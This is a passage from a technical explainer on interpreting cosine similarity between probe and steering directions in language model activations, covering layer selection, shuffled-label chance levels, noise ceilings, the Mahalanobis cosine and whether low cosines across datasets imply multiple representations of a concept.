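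The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became much more similar in the middle ones. In the Llama and Mistral models, the angle between them began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25. After that, it levelled off on most datasets. It rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, and on a set of political claims.

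Context usually made the vectors longer as well. In Llama's final layer, the ratio of squared lengths averaged 1.18 on a set of geographical claims, or about a 9% increase in length.

The right angles in the early layers may not mean that context rotates a well-formed truth direction. Probes often classified truth poorly there, and vectors that consist mostly of unrelated differences are usually close to perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. The agreement in the middle layers is also ambiguous. Each vector compares a prompt to support a claim with a prompt to refute it, so both vectors contain the model's representation of that instruction. This shared part could make the directions more similar even if their truth components differed, and averaging angles claim by claim can't cancel it. Adarsh and colleagues found that steering along the vectors reliably flips the model's output, but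 a representation of the instruction could do that too.

### Choosing a layer

The best layer depends on the task and the prompt. Poulis and colleagues could detect truth several layers earlier for simple statements about cities than for arithmetic. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained logistic classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to recognise six emotions in tweets. Accuracy peaked at 0.57 in early layers with no instruction, and at 0.81 in layers 25 to 27 when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion.

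Differences between peak layers can also be due to chance. Nabi's difference-of-means direction did best at layer 18 and the logistic direction at layer 12, but each made only one error in 400 examples at its best layer. Gangloff chose the best layer of a 64-layer model 30 times using random halves of the texts, and got layer 24 ten times and layer 60 twenty times.

Comparing the directions from each objective's best layer therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of depth. Suppose a logistic probe and a difference of means give identical directions at every layer, and those directions change across layers as in the first worked example. If one direction comes from layer 12 and the other from layer 18, their cosine is 0.51, entirely because of the difference in depth.

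The same confusion can affect comparisons between datasets. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed steering vectors for several kinds of cue in prompts, each at its own selected layer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another despite coming from layers 12 to 41. The vectors that had low cosines with the others all came from layers 1 to 7. Those low cosines could be due to the layer, the cue or both. The paper also compares vectors at a common layer, which rules out a difference in layer as the cause.

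A layer's depth can also confound tests of its importance. Henry proposed taking the direction from the layer just after it stops rotating. In 341 of 493 cases, removing the direction there reduced the final separation between the classes more than removing it at the layer where separation peaks. But the proposed layer is always at or after the peak, and later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the separation. Compared with control layers at a similar depth, removal at the proposed layer had a larger effect in only 263 cases, which is no better than chance.

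Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the result. If 32 layers are equally good and each measured AUROC has a random error of 0.01, the highest will be about 0.02 too high on average, or somewhat less if errors at neighbouring layers are correlated. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate data. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) swept all layers on validation data, then used layer 13 of Llama 2 and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 in all later experiments. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) fitted a new difference of means at each layer on 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. It used only layers whose direction reached a cross-validated AUROC of 0.90, and chose the best layer on the arithmetic statements alone before applying its direction to the paradoxes.

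A sound comparison of objectives would combine these precautions:

1. Choose several layers in advance, for example at 25, 50 and 75% of the model's depth. Fit every objective at each of them, and compare the objectives only within a layer.
2. To measure change with depth, keep the objective, examples and token position the same. Adjust the penalty for the size of the activations at each layer.
3. Repeat the measurement on random halves of the data, taking the direction at one layer from one half and the direction at the other layer from the other half. With random labels, this cosine averages about zero, whereas using the same examples at both layers can give 0.9. Real directions will also score lower because each estimate is noisy, so the result needs a noise ceiling for comparison.
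4. If the application needs a single layer, choose it for each objective on validation data, and test it on data that played no part in the choice. Report the results at the layers fixed in advance as well.

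## How high must a cosine similarity be to mean something?

There is no universal threshold. Unrelated directions seldom have a cosine of exactly 0, and two estimates of the same direction almost never reach 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 19 times the typical size for random directions. But in some datasets shuffled labels can produce a cosine of 0.3 by chance, and in others two estimates of the same direction have a cosine no higher than that. A cosine therefore needs to be compared with the values that unrelated directions and repeated estimates of the same direction give on the same data. The choice of inner product also matters, because the ordinary cosine weights all coordinates equally, including those that barely affect a probe's scores.

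### The chance level

The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. At that size, about one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.031 or below −0.031.

Differences of means from shuffled labels are not random in this sense. They consist entirely of sampling noise, which is largest in the directions along which activations vary most. If a few directions hold most of the variance, two such differences both lie mostly within those few, so their cosine tends to be farther from zero. Its typical size is about 1/√k, where k is the effective number of dimensions:

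k = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

These are the variances along the principal components. If 100 components had equal variance and the rest had none, k would be 100 and the typical cosine 0.1. Real activations can be this concentrated. Ying and colleagues, studying different kinds of truth, put the effective dimensionality of their 8,192-dimensional data below 100, though an appendix says below 200.

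Fitted probes have a different chance level from differences of means. Suppose ten components have a variance of 1,000 each and the other 4,086 have a variance of 1. Then k is about 20, and differences of means from shuffled labels have a typical cosine of 0.22. The Fisher formula divides by the variance, so with ample data its directions spread over the 4,086 low-variance components, and the typical cosine falls back to 0.016. A logistic probe trained with a penalty would have a typical cosine somewhere between these two values.

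Sampling error can also push the cosine towards one sign. Suppose a researcher computes directions for anger and happiness by subtracting the mean of the same neutral recordings from each emotion's mean. Any sampling error in the neutral mean then enters both directions. If all three groups were equally large and did not really differ, the expected cosine would be 0.5. Subtracting the average over all groups instead pushes the cosine below zero. With five equally large groups that do not really differ, the expected cosine between any two directions is −0.25.

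| Two meaningless directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random, 4,096 dimensions | typically ±0.016 |
| Differences of means, 100 effective dimensions | typically ±0.1 |
| Differences of means, 20 effective dimensions | typically ±0.22 |
| Differences of means that share one class | about 0.5 |
| Differences of means from the same examples at neighbouring layers | about 0.9 |

Raw activations also have a high baseline cosine similarity, as the earlier comparison of text and images showed. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a high baseline for 128 random Wikidata entities in several language models and attributes it to a dominant direction that the activations share.

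### The shuffled-label test

Researchers don't need to work out the chance level from theory, because they can measure it:

1. Shuffle the labels within each dataset, keeping the class sizes. If the examples come in pairs, swap the labels within random pairs instead. If a whole group of examples has one label, such as all the sentences from one template, reassign labels by group.
2. Recompute both directions with the same objective, penalty, layer and preprocessing, and take their cosine.
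3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and report how often a shuffled cosine is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the two datasets share examples or a class, the shuffled versions have to share them too. Otherwise the test doesn't account for the agreement that comes from shared noise.

Passing this test shows only that the labels in both datasets are related to the activations in some common way, and the common factor could be a confounder such as text length. A failure doesn't show that the directions are unrelated, because a real similarity may go undetected in small samples.

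### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling for a difference of means has a simple formula. If δ is the true difference between the class means, two estimates from separate samples are δ + e₁ and δ + e₂, where the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and average to zero. The inner product of the two estimates then averages |δ|², because every term containing an error averages to zero.

The errors do make each estimate longer. Let tr(Σ) be the sum of the within-class variances over all dimensions. Averaging n₊ activations leaves an error with a total variance of tr(Σ)/n₊, and the other class adds tr(Σ)/n₋. The average squared length of an estimate is therefore |δ|² + tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Dividing the average inner product by the average squared length gives

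noise ceiling ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

If tr(Σ) is 100 times |δ|² and each class has 200 examples, the second term in the denominator is 100 × (1/200 + 1/200) × |δ|² = |δ|², so the ceiling is 0.5.

| Examples per class | Noise ceiling | Cosine of one estimate with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

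The last column is the square root of the ceiling, because only one of the two vectors contains an error.

Probes can classify well even when the ceiling on their cosine similarity is low. If the noise in this example is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the classes are 6.4 standard deviations apart along δ. With 200 examples per class, each estimated direction has an AUROC of about 0.999 on new data, but two such directions have a cosine of only 0.5. A researcher who saw that cosine might easily conclude, mistakenly, that the two probes detect different things.

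Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested an equivalent formula, which he calls a noise floor, and it matched simulations in 11 settings to within 0.0015. He also measured the ceiling in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, using 256 of each. Directions from separate halves of the prompts had cosines of 0.979 to 0.994 at six layers, within 0.0008 of the formula's predictions. Each half had 128 prompts per class, so directions from two full sets of 256 per class would have slightly higher cosines, about 0.989 to 0.997. These classes are much farther apart than those in the example above, with tr(Σ) only 0.4 to 1.4 times |δ|².

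The formula uses only the total variance, so the noise need not be equal in every direction. But the shape of the noise affects how much the cosine varies between pairs of samples. When the noise has few effective dimensions, a single split can give a misleading cosine, so it is better to average over many splits.

### Reading a cosine against its ceiling

Two directions may be identical if their cosine is near the ceiling, but a cosine clearly below it is evidence that they differ if they come from separate samples.

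Varshney discusses a published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B and a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The original study did not report how many prompts it used to compute this cosine. Extrapolating from Qwen, Varshney puts the ceiling for half-samples between 0.96 and 0.998, depending on the number of prompts and on how class separation grows with model width. The published cosine could therefore be above or below the ceiling, so it doesn't by itself establish that quantisation left the direction unchanged.

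In his own test, Varshney computed the direction from 89 prompts per class in Qwen and in two quantised copies. He compared each cosine with the ceiling measured in the quantised model, because quantisation could also make the estimates noisier.

| Precision of the copy | Cosine with the original direction | Ceiling in the copy, from half-samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

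The 8-bit cosine is above the ceiling because both directions come from the same prompts and share most of their sampling error. This shared error should have raised the 4-bit cosine too, but that cosine still fell below the ceiling by three times the ceiling's variation between splits. This is good evidence that 4-bit quantisation rotated the direction, by about 15 degrees. The test could not have detected a much smaller rotation, and it doesn't show whether this one affects steering.

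The ceiling also depends on how the researcher splits the data. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction was the mean activation for one emotion minus the mean for neutral speech, with 800 clips per emotion from ten speakers. Kuli split the clips by speaker, with five speakers in each half. At layer 24, the angry direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other half and 0.60 with the surprised direction from that other half. Splitting the clips at random would probably have given a much higher ceiling, because the same voices would have been in both halves. A researcher who wants a direction to hold for new speakers, topics or templates should split by speaker, topic or template.

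A cosine of 0.60 is close to the ceiling of 0.65, so anger and surprise differ from neutral speech in nearly the same way. The two emotions are still separable in the model's activations, since a logistic probe at the same layer distinguished them with 87.5% accuracy in speakers it had not been trained on. Two difference-of-means directions can be almost parallel because they share a large component, and the small remainder can still separate the classes.

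### Correcting for noise

When two directions come from independent samples, noise lowers their expected cosine by a known factor:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ceiling of A × ceiling of B)

Estimation errors pull the observed cosine between two probe directions toward zero, because they lengthen both vectors but add nothing to the inner product on average. Dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two directions' reliabilities estimates the true cosine. A direction's reliability here is the cosine between two estimates of it from independent samples of the same size. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same formula for correlations.

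The ceilings in this formula must apply to samples as large as those behind the observed cosine. Splitting a dataset gives the ceiling r for half the data, which is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it:

ceiling for the full sample = 2r / (1 + r)

Suppose directions from two datasets have a cosine of 0.40 and half-sample ceilings of 0.50 and 0.60. The full-sample ceilings are 0.67 and 0.75, and the square root of their product is 0.71. The corrected cosine is 0.40/0.71 = 0.57. Using the half-sample ceilings by mistake would give 0.73.

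A researcher can also calculate the ceiling from the formula with |δ|² and tr(Σ), but the squared length of the measured difference overestimates |δ|² because it includes the noise. Subtracting tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) corrects for this. Varshney ran a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class. When the true distance between the class means was 3 (in units of the noise's standard deviation per dimension), the estimated distance averaged 5.0 without the correction and 2.99 with it. When the true distance was 0.5, the averages were 4.0 and 0.44.

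No correction is reliable when the signal is very weak. At a true distance of 0.5, the corrected squared length was negative in 31% of the simulated datasets. If both ceilings are 0.1, the correction multiplies the observed cosine and any error in it by ten, so the result can exceed 1. With signals this weak, it is more honest to report that the data cannot determine the cosine.

The correction also assumes that the two directions have independent errors. A dataset of statements about cities and a dataset of their negations contain the same cities, so the two directions share some errors, and dividing by the ceilings overcorrects. Computing one direction from half the cities and the other from the rest solves this.

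*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a false-negative direction with a false-positive one, and also subtracts one from the other and tests the result on new patients. If the two directions are the same, the result is mostly noise and should have an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would show that at least part of the difference is real.

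### Fitted probes need resampling

Logistic and hinge probes have no equally simple ceiling. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of logistic, hinge and difference-of-means directions falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn reference examples. But for logistic and hinge probes, the size of that variance also depends on the loss, the penalty and the distribution of activations near the boundary. The theorem also holds the concept examples fixed, so it leaves out the noise from choosing them.

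The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't apply here either. It assumes that half the data give a noisier estimate of the same direction, but the direction a fitted probe estimates may change when the sample shrinks. If the loss is a sum over examples and C stays the same, halving the data doubles the relative strength of the penalty. On separable data, the maximum-margin direction also depends on which examples are in the sample.

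The practical solution is to refit the probes many times on separate samples of equal size, with the penalty adjusted to that size. If there is only enough data for half-samples, the researcher can also use half-samples to compute the cosine between datasets. Both cosines then contain similar amounts of noise and can be compared directly.

The samples used to estimate a noise ceiling must not overlap, because shared examples raise the cosine. Any two of the refits behind Gao and colleagues' stability scores share about 80% of their examples. With that much overlap, two difference-of-means directions can have a cosine of 0.90 when directions from separate samples of the same size would have a cosine of only 0.5. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods but not as noise ceilings. Bootstrap samples, which draw examples with replacement, also overlap and have the same problem.

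### Is the ordinary inner product the right one?

Every cosine depends on an inner product, and the ordinary one is a choice. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training does not single it out. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activation λ and a vector γ for that token. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all the scores unchanged:

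(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ

The training loss depends only on these scores, so it is the same for both versions of the model, but the cosines between token directions can differ. For example, if A is [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71.

Park and colleagues propose an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as language (English or French) and gender can. This principle leaves one number per dimension undetermined, and they make some further assumptions to estimate the inner product from the inverse covariance of the token vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicularity Park and colleagues observe appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. If so, finding two concepts perpendicular is weak evidence that this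 is the right inner product.

The loss does not give the ordinary inner product a special role, but the optimiser may. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, gradient descent can make the directions of independent concepts nearly perpendicular under that inner product. The paper, which Veitch also co-wrote, refines the earlier argument rather than rejecting it.

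How arbitrary the ordinary cosine is also depends on where in the model a researcher measures it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in ordinary attention heads, one can apply any invertible matrix to the query vectors and compensate in the key vectors without changing what the model computes, so cosines between keys depend partly on an arbitrary choice of weights. This change doesn't affect the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream also preserves its cosines, and most current models normalise activations by their overall size before each layer uses them, so stretching a single coordinate would usually change the computation. The ordinary cosine is therefore less arbitrary in the residual stream than Park and colleagues' argument alone would suggest.

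The cosine between a probe and a difference of means also depends on the units of the activations. If every activation's second coordinate becomes ten times larger, so does the second coordinate of the difference of means, but an equivalent probe needs a weight ten times smaller on that coordinate. Suppose both vectors are (1, 1) at first, with a cosine of 1. After the change, the difference of means is (1, 10) and the probe is (1, 0.1), so their cosine is 0.20. The probe still gives each activation the same score as before, and the gap between the two classes' average scores is still 2.

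### The Mahalanobis cosine

For detection, what matters is how similarly two probes score the data. The Mahalanobis cosine measures this by weighting the inner product by the covariance Σ of a chosen dataset:

Mahalanobis cosine = u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

Here Σ is the total covariance across both classes. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on that dataset, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, and changing the units of a coordinate doesn't affect it. (The better-known Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ because it compares data points instead of probes.)

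Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01.

| Probes | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 | 0.998 |
| (1, 100) and (−1, 100) | 0.9998 | 0 |

The first two probes rank examples almost identically, although their directions look nearly opposite, because the second coordinate varies too little to change the ranking much. In the second pair, the small weights on the first coordinate affect the scores as much as the large weights on the second, so the scores are uncorrelated even though the directions look identical.

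### Predicting how well a probe transfers

In their tests of transfer between kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues also compared each probe with a reference probe trained on the test dataset's own labels. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which covered seven question-answering datasets, the ordinary cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost on a new task.

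In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the result to 24 datasets and three models. They split each target dataset in half, fit the reference probe and computed the covariance on one half, and measured AUROC on the other.

| Model and datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
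| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

At three other layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the Mahalanobis cosine.

They also explain why the relationship is so nearly straight. Both quantities depend on the probe's signal-to-noise ratio s on the target data, which is the gap between the average scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation within a class. By the earlier formula for Gaussian scores, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). For balanced classes, the Mahalanobis cosine with the target's Fisher direction is

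(s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

where z is the Fisher direction's own signal-to-noise ratio, the highest that any direction can reach. When z is large, this is close to s/√(4 + s²).

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

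Both curves flatten at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. A Mahalanobis cosine of about 0.67 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9. The slope at the centre is 1/√π, or 0.564, for every task with a large z, so a single line fits many datasets.

If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, with little variation within each class, its scores are practically the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then practically the correlation between the other probe's scores and the true labels, which equals s/√(4 + s²). The cosine should therefore track AUROC.

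In these experiments, z ranged from 22 to 2,725. Overfitting probably inflated these values, because the calculation uses the same half of the data that determined the Fisher direction, often with fewer examples than dimensions. An AUROC of 0.95 on new data requires an s of only 2.3. The relationship stays linear despite overfitting, because overfitting also makes the reference scores resemble the labels. However, this makes the high R² weaker evidence about the geometry of language models than it might appear.

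### When the prediction fails

Replacing the logistic reference probes with differences of means lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79 on the main truthfulness data. The scores from a difference of means can vary a lot within each class, so a probe that agrees with those scores may not agree with the labels. The theory restricts only the reference probe, so a researcher can still estimate how well a difference of means will detect something in new data by comparing it with a logistic or Fisher probe trained on those data.

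Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte identify three other failures:

- **The wrong covariance.** With the within-class covariance in place of the total covariance, the Mahalanobis cosine becomes s/z, which doesn't flatten as AUROC does. R² fell to 0.83.
- **Classes that overlap heavily.** When z is small, each task has its own slope. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line had an R² of 0.67.
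- **Unbalanced classes.** The slope becomes steeper as one class becomes rarer. In simulations where the rare class made up anywhere from 50% to 0.4% of the data, R² was 0.84.

The covariances between coordinates are essential. Keeping only each coordinate's own variance reduced R² on the general language tasks from 0.94 to 0.002. Standardising the activations and then taking an ordinary cosine also ignores the covariances, so it is not a substitute.

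### What the Mahalanobis cosine can't tell us

The Mahalanobis cosine normally requires labelled target data to train the reference probe, and a researcher with those labels could measure the transfer AUROC directly. The measure is more useful for explaining why probes transfer, or when a good target probe already exists, because the covariance can then be estimated from unlabelled activations. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that unsupervised methods might supply the reference direction, but they did not test this.

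A high Mahalanobis cosine also doesn't mean that two directions will have similar effects when used for steering. If later layers use the second coordinate, adding (1, 3) and adding (1, −3) push the model in opposite directions, even though their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998. In the earlier truth study, a direction trained on all domains together detected truth broadly, but steering Llama-3.1-8B with it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased that preference. For steering vectors, the ordinary cosine at least compares the changes made to the activations, but only an intervention can show how those changes affect the model.

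The Mahalanobis cosine also depends on the dataset used to compute the covariance. If another dataset had variances of 0.01 and 100 instead of 100 and 0.01, the Mahalanobis cosine between (1, 3) and (1, −3) would be almost −1. Two probes can therefore agree on one dataset and disagree on another, so a paper that reports a Mahalanobis cosine has to name the dataset.

A Mahalanobis cosine needs its own chance level and noise ceiling. With 100 effective dimensions, random probes have a typical Mahalanobis cosine of 0.1, compared with an ordinary cosine of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The noise ceiling for fitted probes is often higher with the Mahalanobis cosine than with the ordinary one, because much of the probes' instability is in low-variance directions that hardly affect the scores. The shuffled-label test and the comparison of separate samples work as before, with the Mahalanobis cosine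 in place of the ordinary one.

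## Does a low cosine between datasets show that a concept has several directions?

Researchers sometimes learn a direction for the same concept on two datasets, find a low cosine between the two directions, and conclude that the model represents the concept in more than one way. This inference treats each learned direction as a copy of something in the model. In practice, a learned direction is a sum:

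learned direction = shared part + dataset-specific part + confounds + estimation error

Every part except the shared one lowers the cosine, unless both datasets have it. Only the dataset-specific part would mean that the model has several representations of the concept.

### Low cosines for rhetoric and correctness

Yao and colleagues found cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4 between directions for rhetorical questions learned on Twitter (RQ) and on Reddit (SRAQ). The cosines were low for all three objectives. The directions still transferred, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset, but they ranked its questions differently from a probe trained on it. The top-scoring 20% of questions in the two rankings often had a Jaccard index below 0.2, which on RQ means they shared fewer than 67 of 200 questions.

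To see what each direction picks out, they scored SRAQ's paragraphs with both, using differences of means from layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. The paragraph that scored highest on the SRAQ direction argues that humans overrate themselves, and it opens each new stage of the argument with a question such as "Who but us cares?" Short, self-contained questions tended to score highest on the RQ direction. The top paragraph there was legal advice ending with a joke phrased as a question, and it ranked 230th on the SRAQ direction. The second was labelled "informational" because the writer really wanted to know why some people were seeking visitation rights.

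Yao and colleagues conclude that the two directions capture different kinds of rhetoric. The top 1% of paragraphs also differed in length, averaging 189 tokens under the SRAQ direction and 126 under the RQ direction. Yao and colleagues treat length as a rough sign of extended argument, but the SRAQ direction may contain a component for length.

Azizian and colleagues make a stronger claim about truth, calling the directions they found on different datasets orthogonal. They trained logistic probes on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The clearest exception was TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets whose probes had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Orthogonal vectors have a cosine of 0, whereas a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of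 60 degrees and far above chance in 3,584 dimensions. The cosine was also only a weak predictor of transfer loss, and that result rests on just seven tasks.

They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when two coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe may keep either one. Two probes with no coordinates in common can therefore still give similar scores.

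In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of MMLU (academic knowledge), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each direction was the average difference between the activation for the correct answer and the mean activation for the wrong ones. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no pair of directions had a cosine above about 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10.

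### Rival explanations and their tests

Each rival explanation predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Explanation of the low cosine | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Compare it with the noise ceiling of each dataset | The cosine is close to what the ceilings allow |
| Low-variance noise in fitted weights | Strengthen the penalty, or use the Mahalanobis cosine | Similarity rises while held-out AUROC barely changes |
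| Different prompts or formats | Put both datasets into the same set of varied prompts | Similarity rises |
| Other confounds, such as length | Match the classes on the confound within each dataset | Similarity rises |
| Different concepts under one label | Score examples on which the concepts disagree | The directions follow different concepts |
| A shared direction mixed with specific ones | Train on all datasets but one and test on that one | The probe transfers, but a probe trained on the last dataset does better |

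The last two explanations do involve several directions in the model. Unlike the simple conclusion, they allow for those directions to represent different concepts or to coexist with a general direction.

### Sampling noise and low-variance weights

Sampling noise matters most for SRAQ, which has 384 training questions. If the training set has the same class balance as the full dataset, about 241 of them are rhetorical and 143 informational. If the noise is also equal in all 64 dimensions of the projected activations and the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.8, the noise ceiling is about 0.67 for SRAQ and 0.95 for RQ. Correcting for both ceilings raises cosines of 0.2–0.4 to 0.25–0.50.

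On these assumptions, noise explains only a small part of the gap. But if additional variance in other directions made the activations' total variance four times as large, the corrected cosines would be 0.38 to 0.77. Measuring SRAQ's ceiling from half-samples would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

The projection may lower the cosine further for the trained probes, because Yao and colleagues computed the 64 principal components separately for each dataset. Suppose the true direction is the same in both datasets and has three equal, perpendicular parts. One part lies within both sets of components, one only within RQ's and one only within SRAQ's. Projection turns the direction into (1, 1, 0) for RQ and (1, 0, 1) for SRAQ, so the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5. Computing one set of components from both datasets would avoid this.

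The transfer results also suggest that the ordinary cosine understates the similarity. If the noise were equal in every direction,

transfer AUROC = Φ(cosine × s/√2)

where s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the target dataset's own direction. For a target direction with an AUROC of 0.85, cosines of 0.2 to 0.4 predict a transfer AUROC of 0.58 to 0.66. The observed values of 0.7 to 0.8 would require cosines of 0.5 to 0.8.

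Noise probably explains part of Armstrong and colleagues' result too. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction beat the model's own answer probabilities by 20 points on MMLU biology, while the direction learned from MMLU itself gave no improvement. MMLU's validation sets have only 10 to 30 questions per subject. A direction learned from so few questions is poorly estimated, so a low cosine with it is weak evidence about how the model represents biology.

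Even the ARC directions, each estimated from 50 questions, are noisy. The paper gives the length of each average difference relative to its typical standard deviation per dimension, from which we can estimate that the noise ceiling is at most about 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosines in the Llama model may be lower partly because its directions are harder to estimate.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, a revised version from October 2026, reported that the directions from knowledge benchmarks agree and that only TruthfulQA's is nearly perpendicular. TruthfulQA's difference already looked more substantial in the earlier version. In the three smaller models, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45. The gap could reflect a different kind of correctness or a difference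 in how TruthfulQA words its right and wrong answers.

Low-variance weights can hide similarity even in large samples. In an extreme case from the study of different kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, discussed in the section on detection, the probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the ordinary cosine between the two domains' probes was near zero. The main probes had a weak penalty. In two pairs of Qwen models, the researchers had to make the penalty 10,000 times stronger to find that chat training had moved sycophantic lying away from other kinds of truth.

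This explanation fits the results on rhetorical questions less well. Yao and colleagues had already discarded the components with the least variance, and they also found low cosines with the difference of means, which does not magnify low-variance components.

### Prompts as confounds

A high noise ceiling can give false confidence if both halves of the data use the same prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use. Pairing each test version with each ordinary-use version gave 36 differences of means for each of ten models, all computed from the same tasks.

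| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Same wordings, separate halves of the tasks | 0.9995 |
| Different wordings | 0.375 |

More tasks would not have helped, because for one pair of wordings, the direction found from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. Wording also affected conclusions about scale. In four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and the probe's score from +0.94 to −0.82.

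This is a severe case because the wording distinguishes the two classes. In most datasets, both classes share a format, so any constant effect of the format cancels in the difference of means, but the format can still change how the model represents the concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in several prompt formats. The changes between formats lay mostly along the same few directions, and ten principal components accounted for 71 to 75% of the change. The paper attributes these changes to register, the style of language appropriate to a situation.

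Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes its truth directions and can make probes generalise better to factual tasks. Two datasets with different instructions can therefore give different directions even if their statements are similar.

Averaging directions over prompts reduces the problem. If directions from unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.375, the averages of two separate sets of ten would have an expected cosine of about 0.86. Using the same prompt for both datasets would remove the difference between prompts, but any agreement might then depend on that prompt.

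### Different concepts under one label

"Correct" can mean that an answer is right or that the model judges it to be right. The two usually agree, so an ordinary correctness probe could follow either. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered maths and film questions, then judged in a separate turn whether its answer was correct. Lu tested directions on conflict cases, meaning right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

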